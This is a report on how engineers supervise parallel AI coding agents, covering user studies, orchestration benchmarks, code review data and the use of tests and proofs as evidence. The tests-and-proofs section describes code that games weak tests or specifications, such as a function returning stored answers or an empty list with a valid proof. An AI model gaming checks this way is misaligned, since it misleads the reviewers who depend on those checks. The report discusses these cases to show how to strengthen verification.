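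Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. This often made the windows so small that they missed details. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

The last practice, triaging, is deciding which agent needs attention first. Participants looked for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or were taking unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, even though these needed an immediate response. Like the drone operators, they would discover that an agent had been stuck for some time.

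### What the ParallelPilot experiment found

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that supports all five practices. It identifies which tasks depend on each other or touch the same files, and proposes which tasks to run at the same time. It keeps a log of each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

Sixteen Microsoft employees tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small applications, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tickets in each. The researchers varied the order and which application was paired with the tool. In each application, two tickets required changes to the same file and another two had to be done in sequence, so participants had a reason to plan.

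With ParallelPilot, participants completed 0.445 tickets a minute, 63% more than the 0.272 without it. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. The average number of agents they ran at their busiest moment rose from 2.31 to 3.25. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the effort of tracking agents fell from 4.63 to 2.75, and their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed help rose from 3.63 to 6.19.

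The measured gain in speed may be an underestimate, because participants who finished all six tickets had nothing more to do, and six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned from it when working without it. But participants did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything, which is the work that limits the queue. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change in the code. An engineer who had to approve those changes for production might have gained much less.

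Participants' rating of how in control they felt rose from 3.94 to 4.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents barely changed. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the contrast with noticing is large, and Long and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A dashboard can show that an agent is stuck, but the developer still has to understand the code to know what to tell it.

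Some participants also felt that the tool had made them less familiar with the work. Checking each session by hand had forced them to reconstruct what the agent was doing, and they did this less once a summary was available. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". If this familiarity helps developers review code, they could lose some of the time saved on monitoring when they come to review, but the experiment didn't measure that.

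### Switching costs and fatigue

Each time an engineer returns to an agent, they have to remember the task, the agent's approach, and which earlier decisions still apply, which adds to the interaction time. In the queue example, ten extra minutes per change would lengthen a half-hour review to 40 minutes and reduce the engineer's capacity from 2 reviews an hour to 1.5. Three agents that keep submitting would then be enough to make the backlog grow without limit.

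None of these studies directly measured how long a person needs to get their bearings when they turn to a drone or an agent. Cummings and Mitchell tracked operators' mouse clicks, but the clicks showed only which drone each person was working on. The evidence on coding agents consists mainly of what developers say about their own work.

Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, says he can supervise at most three or four agents, depending on how complex the tasks are. He finds that he gets more code he is willing to merge from three threads of work that he reviews well than from six that he half-supervises. Part of the strain, he says, comes from knowing that an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes may be going wrong. He also cites Willison, who says that running four agents in parallel leaves him exhausted for the day by 11 a.m. One of the Microsoft interviewees expected that keeping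 track of several features at once would soon leave their brain "fried".

For a two-hour session with three agents, Osmani gives each agent a task that it can finish in that time and that he can review in 30 minutes. With those times, the simple formula would allow five agents. Using three leaves time for switching, for questions that come up during the work, and for reviews that take longer than expected.

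The type of task matters as much as the number of agents. Willison's most extreme case, as of November 2025, was six agents in six terminal windows, each following the same instructions to make the same routine upgrade to a different plugin, so he had little context to reload when he moved between them. Osmani says two agents working on new architectural problems tire him faster than four doing well-defined migrations.

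His main advice is to match the number of agents to how much code the engineer can review properly, which he thinks means a low single-digit number for most people. The engineer should also leave some slack, because operators in studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same is true of engineers, three agents are slightly too many in the queue example, because reviewing their changes takes 75% of the engineer's time.

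Osmani recommends reviewing several finished changes in one sitting, so that the engineer switches less often between reviewing and other work. Some changes then wait longer, which matters little if they are independent. Reviewing in batches doesn't help with questions that arise while an agent is working, which he says can't be left to pile up. He keeps difficult problems, such as strange bugs and architectural decisions, out of the parallel work. For the rest, he has agents prove routine points themselves, for example with a passing test or a screenshot, so that he can save his attention for what needs judgement.

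Osmani thinks engineers often notice their limit too late, because a screen full of running agents feels productive. He suggests starting with one agent fewer than seems right and watching the quality of the reviews. Once an engineer starts accepting changes they aren't confident in, the fleet is too large for that session.

### Whether orchestrator agents remove the limit

An orchestrator agent lets one engineer run more agents and may ease these limits, since the engineer deals mainly with that one agent. In January 2026, Willison described an experiment in which Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. In nearly a week, they wrote more than a million lines of code for a new web browser. At first the project's automatic checks were failing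 and it had no build instructions. After Cursor fixed this, Willison built the browser and found that it displayed pages legibly, with some obvious glitches. A browser suits this approach unusually well, because public test suites already specify much of what it should do.

Smaller experiments can show whether the extra agents helped. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) gave a manager agent a team of agents, each in its own worktree. The manager worked out which parts of the job depended on other parts, assigned the tasks and merged the results. They tested this setup on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries from scratch, and PaperBench, in which they reproduce research papers.

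The teams scored higher than single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, using a team raised the score from 53.1% to 59.1% on Commit0-Lite and from 57.2% to 63.3% on PaperBench. Weaker models sometimes gained much more. Giving a single agent twice as many steps helped far less, and in some cases lowered its score, so the benefit didn't come just from doing more work. But on Commit0-Lite, the Claude team cost about four times as much as a single agent and took more than twice as long.

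Adding agents did not always improve results. On Commit0-Lite, four agents did better than two, but eight did worse than four. On PaperBench, adding agents beyond two raised the cost and the running time but hardly changed the score. Geng and Neubig give two reasons. When the manager divides a job too finely, agents work on closely related code and spend more effort on conflicts. The manager also has more to keep track of, and its mistakes affect the whole team. In two runs on the same library, the teams' code passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the worse run, the manager never assigned an agent to a file that much of the library depended on.

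The manager also slowed the team down when it checked the work, as a human reviewer can. In a trial on eight libraries, having the manager review every round, instead of letting each agent check its own code, raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but increased the running time from about 37 minutes to 61.

Newer agents have similar problems. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, using models chosen in July 2026. Each agent attempted every task twice, once able to start sub-agents and once not. When sub-agents were available, the main agent decided when to divide the work.

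Sub-agents helped most on LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks. They raised Claude Code's success rate from 7.1% to 21.4% and Codex's from 21.4% to 25.0%, while Kimi Code's stayed at 25.0%. The sample contained only 28 LoopsBench tasks, so these percentages represent small numbers of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes a single issue in an existing project, Codex's rate did not change, but Claude Code's fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%.

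Working in parallel usually didn't save time either. The average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, had advertised that an earlier model could cut execution time up to 4.5-fold with up to 100 sub-agents. In Li and colleagues' tests, its successor took longer on average with sub-agents on four of the five benchmarks. Sub-agents did speed up some tasks, cutting the time by at least a fifth in 12.6% of the cases that an agent solved both with and without them.

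Many failures resembled those of a badly managed team. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild the command-line program seqtk. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 of the program's commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. When time ran out, only two had reported back, and no agent had combined or tested the work. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, 17 sub-agents investigated how a program behaved, but none was assigned to write it.

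A third of the coordination problems that Li and colleagues identified involved agents interfering with each other's files or shared environment, and better isolation should prevent many of these. Other problems depended on the benchmarks' time limits, which a company could relax. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so some of the differences on individual tasks are due to luck. The results show that orchestration helps when the work divides cleanly and the main agent makes good use of what the sub-agents return, but given these limitations, they don't show that it must stop helping at a particular number of agents. In the successful cases, sub-agents worked on separate parts, tried alternative solutions, or caught mistakes in the main agent's work.

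Neither study measured how long a person would need to check the result, because automated tests or another model did the judging. An orchestrator spares the engineer from writing every instruction and answering every question, but it doesn't by itself reduce the amount of code to review. If it combines four changes that would each take 30 minutes to review, and the combined change takes two hours, the engineer can approve no more work than before. The engineer can approve more only if the combined change is easier to check than its parts, or if there is something to rely on other than reading all the code. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that speed, one engineer would need between 10 and 21 weeks of full-time work to read the million lines that Cursor's agents wrote in about a week.

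## What happens to code review when agents write most of the code

Before agents, a colleague who reviewed a pull request looked for defects and learned what had changed, so at least one person besides the author understood the new code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists other purposes from earlier research: introducing newcomers to a project, keeping team members aware of each other's work, and giving an organisation some control over what enters its software.

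*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) describes typical reviews of human-written code as short discussions among a few people, followed by quick approval. When people wrote the code, an author who needed two days for a change could submit only two or three a week, which limited how much colleagues had to review, but coding agents remove that limit.

### A company that set out to double its output

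The most detailed evidence of what happens next comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The firm measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on anyone's use.

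The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of each developer's AI use. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none before the mandate. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the increase did not come from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

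AI may not have caused all of this growth. A before-and-after comparison would credit AI with the effects of anything else that changed at the company. Comparing users with non-users would also mislead, because the early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore used staggered difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% after adopting AI while the comparison group's rises by 10%, the method attributes a gain of about 18% to AI (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18).

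By this method, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use typical of April 2026. The second figure is less certain, because being productive may lead developers to use AI more. Two stricter versions of the method also gave smaller estimates. The remaining growth occurred among both AI users and non-users, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

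### How the company kept up with the reviewing

In April 2026, the company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person leaves at least one written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The share with only a silent approval stayed at around 50%. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the starting percentages describe that period.

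| What the pull request received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The company's reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth of the reviewer pool to 1.5 times its earlier size. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. About seven in eight of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

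Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer may study a change for an hour and approve it without a word, or skim it and write "looks good". But reviewers with twice as many pull requests, most of them longer than before, probably couldn't have read each one as carefully as they used to.

The company avoided the endless backlog that the simple queue model predicts by letting more and more changes skip substantive review. Late in the study, it also began to let automated reviewers approve some of these changes. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit, or saved edit, to merge, and this figure then fell as more changes skipped such review. For pull requests that received a substantive review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume began to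 rise.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as reviewers engaging more with the code, not as authors having to redo more of it.

The figures on review come from one company with generous budgets and a public target. All its developers got automated review at about the same time, so the researchers could describe the shift but couldn't separate the effect of AI-written code from the effect of management's decisions about reviewing.

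### What revert counts can miss

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly. That share should have risen if weaker review had let much more bad code through.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

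He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. A team usually reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change, and finds the change easier to remove than to repair. The email bug in the credits feature could easily avoid a revert. Most customers would receive their credits, and a few would complain weeks later. By then, other code might depend on the feature, so an engineer would correct the lookup in a new pull request, which wouldn't add to the number of reverts.

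Rapid growth can also lower the revert rate by itself. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always a month after merging them. If output doubles from 100 changes one month to 200 the next, the two reverts in the second month equal only 1% of that month's changes.

Less reassuringly, he and colleagues estimate that each developer's bug fixes at the company grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They identified fixes mainly from titles, and AI tools may write clearer titles than people do, so part of the difference may not be real.

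Code can also become harder to maintain without failing, and people are unlikely to revert a working change because it is somewhat convoluted. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. After adoption, warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by about 18%, and a measure of how difficult the code is to follow rose by about 39%. The projects weren't perfectly matched, and some differences appeared before adoption.

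*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents' changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs, and by some comparisons were less likely. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects and submitted by November 2025. This doesn't contradict the findings on complexity. If each change is as safe as before but a project merges three times as many, those changes will still introduce about three times as many bugs.

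### From more code to more releases

Code passes through several stages before it reaches users, and people still do much of the work at the later ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain from AI remains after these stages. It combines GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which tools. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

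Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

With all three generations of coding tools in use, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without them. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases. The same pattern holds within a single generation. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

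To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a bus company with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh bus. At a very high elasticity, more of one can make up for less of the other. Because 0.25 is fairly close to zero, a team with much more code but no more time to review, test and release it will deliver only a little more.

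Economists often describe such a relationship with a constant-elasticity formula. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If code and human effort have equal weight, then for one stage of the work:

output = [(code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to about 1.26. Adding more code beyond that has almost no effect. The equal weights are only illustrative, so 1.26 is not a forecast, but with any weights, an elasticity this low caps the output gain from faster coding alone.

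Review is only one of the steps between a pull request and a release. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in the release, test the pieces together and publish the result. Some projects release on a fixed schedule, so a count of releases would miss an improvement even if each one contained twice as many features. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

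Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Who reviews agents' changes on GitHub

Duma and colleagues examined who commented on pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks). They also compared agents' changes with people's in a smaller group of projects that had both kinds. The table gives each outcome as a share of all pull requests. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts because one percentage in the paper's text doesn't match the counts.

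| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects (33,596) | Agents' changes, projects with both (9,616) | People's changes, projects with both (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In projects with both agent and human authors, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. These similar rates don't support the explanation that maintainers approve agents' work without checking it, even though people took part in reviewing only 15.9% of agents' changes across all the projects.

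However, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Such an instruction doesn't show that anyone assessed the code, though the person may have read it carefully first.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody read and silently approved it, so people may have looked at more of the agents' changes than the recorded 15.9%. Agarwal and colleagues considered only merged changes. They found that more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025, but that this share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written changes, by early 2026.

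In the same data, agents' changes merged several times faster than people's. He and colleagues found a delay at their company instead, but they compared changes of similar size by the same author. On GitHub, agents may get easier tasks, or the developer who started the agent may merge its work without waiting for anyone else. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent check.

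Findings on the number of review rounds also conflict. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). A study by He and colleagues found no difference at their company.

A study's overall merge rate depends heavily on which agents it includes. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests overall, but 90% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 38% of those from Cognition's Devin. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests in the sample, and without it the overall rate would have been 55%. These differences can't be used to rank the agents by quality, because people may have used them for different tasks and in different projects.

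### Why human review rose in public projects and fell at the company

The increase that Agarwal and colleagues found covers only agents' changes, which at first got much less human review than people's changes and then caught up. The decline at He and colleagues' company covers all pull requests. AI-written and other changes there by the same author in the same month were about equally likely to get a human review. Reviewers had more of everything to review and had not singled out agents' code for less attention.

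The company was also under more pressure. By April 2026, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, while even in late November only 17.8% of the new public pull requests in Amplifying's sample were marked as involving an agent. A company that has set a target for merged pull requests has a strong reason to merge them, whereas an open-source maintainer with no time for a stranger's change can leave it unmerged, which excludes it from Agarwal and colleagues' figures.

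The two studies may also differ in who counts as a reviewer. At the company, a developer counts as the author of a change their agent wrote, so their own check of it doesn't count as a review. In public projects, the agent may appear as the author, and the developer who started the agent may then count as the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether independent review appears more or less common for agents' changes than for people's.

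A project could send every change to a person for review while its reviewers read less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time and commented on less of it.

The company's experience is probably the better guide for a team whose output is growing, because the company's own output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. He and his colleagues advise organisations to set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer check.

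### How reviewers judge agent-written changes

Reviewers say they trust agents' changes less than people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Every respondent answered the same or closely matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
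|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

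Respondents were less willing to rely on tests when approving an AI-written change, but more likely to run or inspect them. That makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because the tests may share the code's mistaken assumptions.

Respondents also looked for a responsible person behind the code. When judging an AI-written change, 57.5% considered the expertise of whoever had prompted the agent, while 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool. Reviewing such a change is difficult partly because there may be nobody who can explain it. A colleague who wrote the email lookup could say why they chose it, but a developer who prompted an agent may never have noticed the choice. To clarify difficult logic, 71% of respondents would ask the author of human-written code, while half would ask the developer who had prompted an agent.

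Reviewers' actual behaviour may differ from these statements. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code labelled as human- or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The task was narrower than reviewing a whole pull request, but the result is still worrying for a company like the one studied by He and colleagues, where AI-written changes were about 56% longer than others.

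Agarwal and colleagues propose an explanation for how reviewers can be suspicious of agents' code and still approve it too easily. They used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory from the causes and effects that practitioners described. In this theory, reviewers who have seen inconsistent output become more sceptical and read more closely. Polished code makes them relax, and a heavy workload leaves them less time and motivation to read carefully. Which effect is strongest depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The researchers present the theory as a set of claims for others to test, since it rests on what practitioners believe.

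The theory also includes a vicious circle, in which a reviewer who skims a change learns less about the code and then finds the next change harder to review. Automated reviewers could take over some of the search for defects, although practitioners disagree about how accurate these tools are. But the tools can't give a colleague the knowledge of the code that comes from reading the change.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

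Maintainers, who decide what enters an open-source project, often review code from people they have never met. A contributor with an agent can now produce a large change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out whether it is correct, whether it suits the project, and who will look after it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey of 239 practitioners, many of them recruited through open-source projects. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 78% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem for 61% and a major one for 26%.

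Passing automated checks helps a contributor less than it used to. If a human author said a change reorganised code without altering its behaviour, and the checks passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept it without asking for more explanation. Only 20% would do so for an AI-written change. Tests may not cover every behaviour such a change could disturb, so the reviewer has to rely partly on the author's word. The difference was smaller for simple clean-up work, at 86% for human-written changes and 74% for AI-written ones. The question about AI-written changes asked specifically about further explanation from a person, which may have exaggerated the differences.

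Many maintainers now decide whether a change deserves a review before they start one. Two-thirds of respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests first, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. A vague or generic AI-generated description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, selected by 65%. About half would also put off a very large change that the contributor hadn't split up, or one that altered the software's behaviour without adding tests. Only 13% said they leave AI-written changes until last as a rule. Some projects have written formal policies on AI contributions.

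These filters save maintainers time but can make it harder for newcomers to learn. Reviewers have traditionally explained their objections at length so that a contributor would do better next time. One respondent had "stopped writing long educational comments" on pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output, but still helped newcomers who showed they understood their change. A beginner who used an agent but studied its work may not be able to show that understanding in a first submission.

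There is some evidence that occasional contributors are already having less success. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers could be rejecting more poor submissions, turning away good ones they have no time to read, or both.

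## Tests, specifications and proofs as evidence that code is right

When agents produce more code than people can read, people need other evidence that it works. Tests, specifications and proofs can provide part of that evidence, and some teams rely on them without reading the code. The value of this evidence depends on how well the checks capture what the software is meant to do, and on whether the agent could have influenced them.

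### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that software meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need, which the specification may have missed.

Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that sorts customers' names. The specification requires ascending order of character code, the number a computer uses to store each character. Capital letters have lower codes than lower-case ones, so "Young" comes before "de Souza". The function may meet its specification for every possible list, but a salesperson who looks for "de Souza" under D won't find it. Checking the function against its specification wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the specification.

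### Example tests and property tests

Sorting numbers is simpler, because people agree on what the right answer is. An engineer might write two example tests, one requiring that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] and the other that [5, 4] becomes [4, 5]. A function that returns stored answers for these two lists and leaves every other list unchanged would pass both. A real attempt at sorting that fails only when a number appears twice would also pass.

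A property test replaces the examples with a rule that must hold for every input. A tool then generates hundreds of random lists and looks for one that breaks the rule. Stored answers no longer help, but the rule has to be strong enough. The obvious one is that no element of the output is larger than the next:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every neighbouring pair

A function that always returns an empty list passes this test, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs. A second rule prevents this by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If the rule didn't require the counts to match, a function could turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] and pass. For any list of numbers, only one output satisfies both rules, so together they specify sorting completely.

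These two rules would not be complete for customer records sorted by surname. If two customers are both called Young, either order satisfies the rules, but staff who had already sorted the list by date may expect the older record to stay first. The specification would need a third rule that records with the same surname keep their existing order.

Even with the right rules, a property test only samples the possible inputs. If the function fails on lists of more than 10,000 elements and the tool never generates one that long, the test will pass.

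### Testing the tests

Mutation testing plants faults in a program to estimate how many faults a set of tests would catch. A tool copies the program, makes one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a line, and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault. If the tool plants 200 faults, one at a time, and the tests catch 150, the mutation score is 75%.

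An engineer can use the 50 surviving faults to look for gaps in the tests. Several may have survived because no test contains a repeated number. Others may be harmless. For example, a change that makes the function swap two equal numbers doesn't change the sorted list, so no test could detect it. If 10 of the 50 are harmless, the tests caught 150 of the 190 real faults, or 79%.

A high mutation score shows that the tests would fail if the code's behaviour changed, but not that the behaviour is right. If an agent writes a test that wrongly requires "Young" to come before "de Souza", mutation testing will only show that the test fails when this order changes.

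*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin, that grades the tests an agent submits with a bug fix. The grader runs the tests on the original code, which still contains the bug. They must fail there, because a test that passes both before and after the fix is no evidence that the fix worked.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every input, including lists that no test would contain. For example, an insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof that it works relies on an invariant, a statement that is true after every step. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the first k elements are in order and the whole list still contains the same elements as the input.

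This is true at the start, when k is 0. If it is true after k steps, putting the next element in its place makes it true after k + 1. Once k equals the length of the list, the first k elements are the whole list, so the function has sorted it. A program called a prover or proof checker confirms that each step follows logically, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The engineer's main task is then to check the specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, an agent can write a function that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that it is correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking software, where one rule requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. A function that also emptied every other account would satisfy that rule, so the specification needs further rules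 to exclude it.

A short specification, such as one for sorting, is much easier to check than the code. A specification for the credits feature would have to cover refunds, failed payments, and duplicate messages from Stripe, and could become as hard to review as the code.

An engineer also needs to know which property the proof establishes. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) distinguishes proofs that a program computes the right result from proofs that it is free of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. A sorting function proved only to be free of run-time errors might still return the list unsorted. Either kind of proof also leaves some things to trust, such as the compiler, which could introduce an error when it turns the source code into machine code.

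### How well agents write verified code

Until recently, writing proofs by hand took so much work that only a few critical systems had them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler that has taken roughly 20 years to develop. Agents can now write many of the proofs.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that the code met them. After a failed attempt, the model received the checker's error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Results varied widely between three languages designed for or adapted to verification.

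| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of these successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another source. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they established something other than what people had intended.

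By August 2026, Ye and colleagues were testing agents on whole repositories. They rebuilt 43 software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and counted a project as solved only if the agent wrote all the required code and proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects. Agents sometimes made the task easier by choosing a simpler algorithm that met the same specifications. They had the most trouble with properties that depended on several parts of a project, where a change to one part could break the proofs of another.

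The researchers also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed during the benchmark's preparation. Impossible specifications are easier to detect this way than overly weak ones, because code can satisfy a weak specification without contradiction.

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic and networking software and prove properties of it. He gave strategic directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees altogether. For one of them, FrodoKEM, he estimates that a junior developer needed six weeks for comparable work, while the agent needed about six hours of his time. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or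 about 20-fold after allowing for review and for building the agent's instructions. He offers this single comparison only as an illustration.

A larger project required much more supervision. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports the verification of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Agents worked on it over 102 days, and the researchers sent them 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. Most were short instructions to finish a particular proof, while longer ones settled which abstraction an agent should use. The work cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the rental of virtual machines, not counting the researchers' time.

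*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. Its author, Philipp, used a fleet of agents to design and verify a neural network chip in a few weeks of evenings and weekends, and concludes that machine verification is now essential to working at the speed of AI. That conclusion is most persuasive where people can state precisely what the software must do. Philipp's project also included a messaging app, and he notes that no proof could show whether its interface was smooth or looked acceptable.

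### Bugs that survived the proofs

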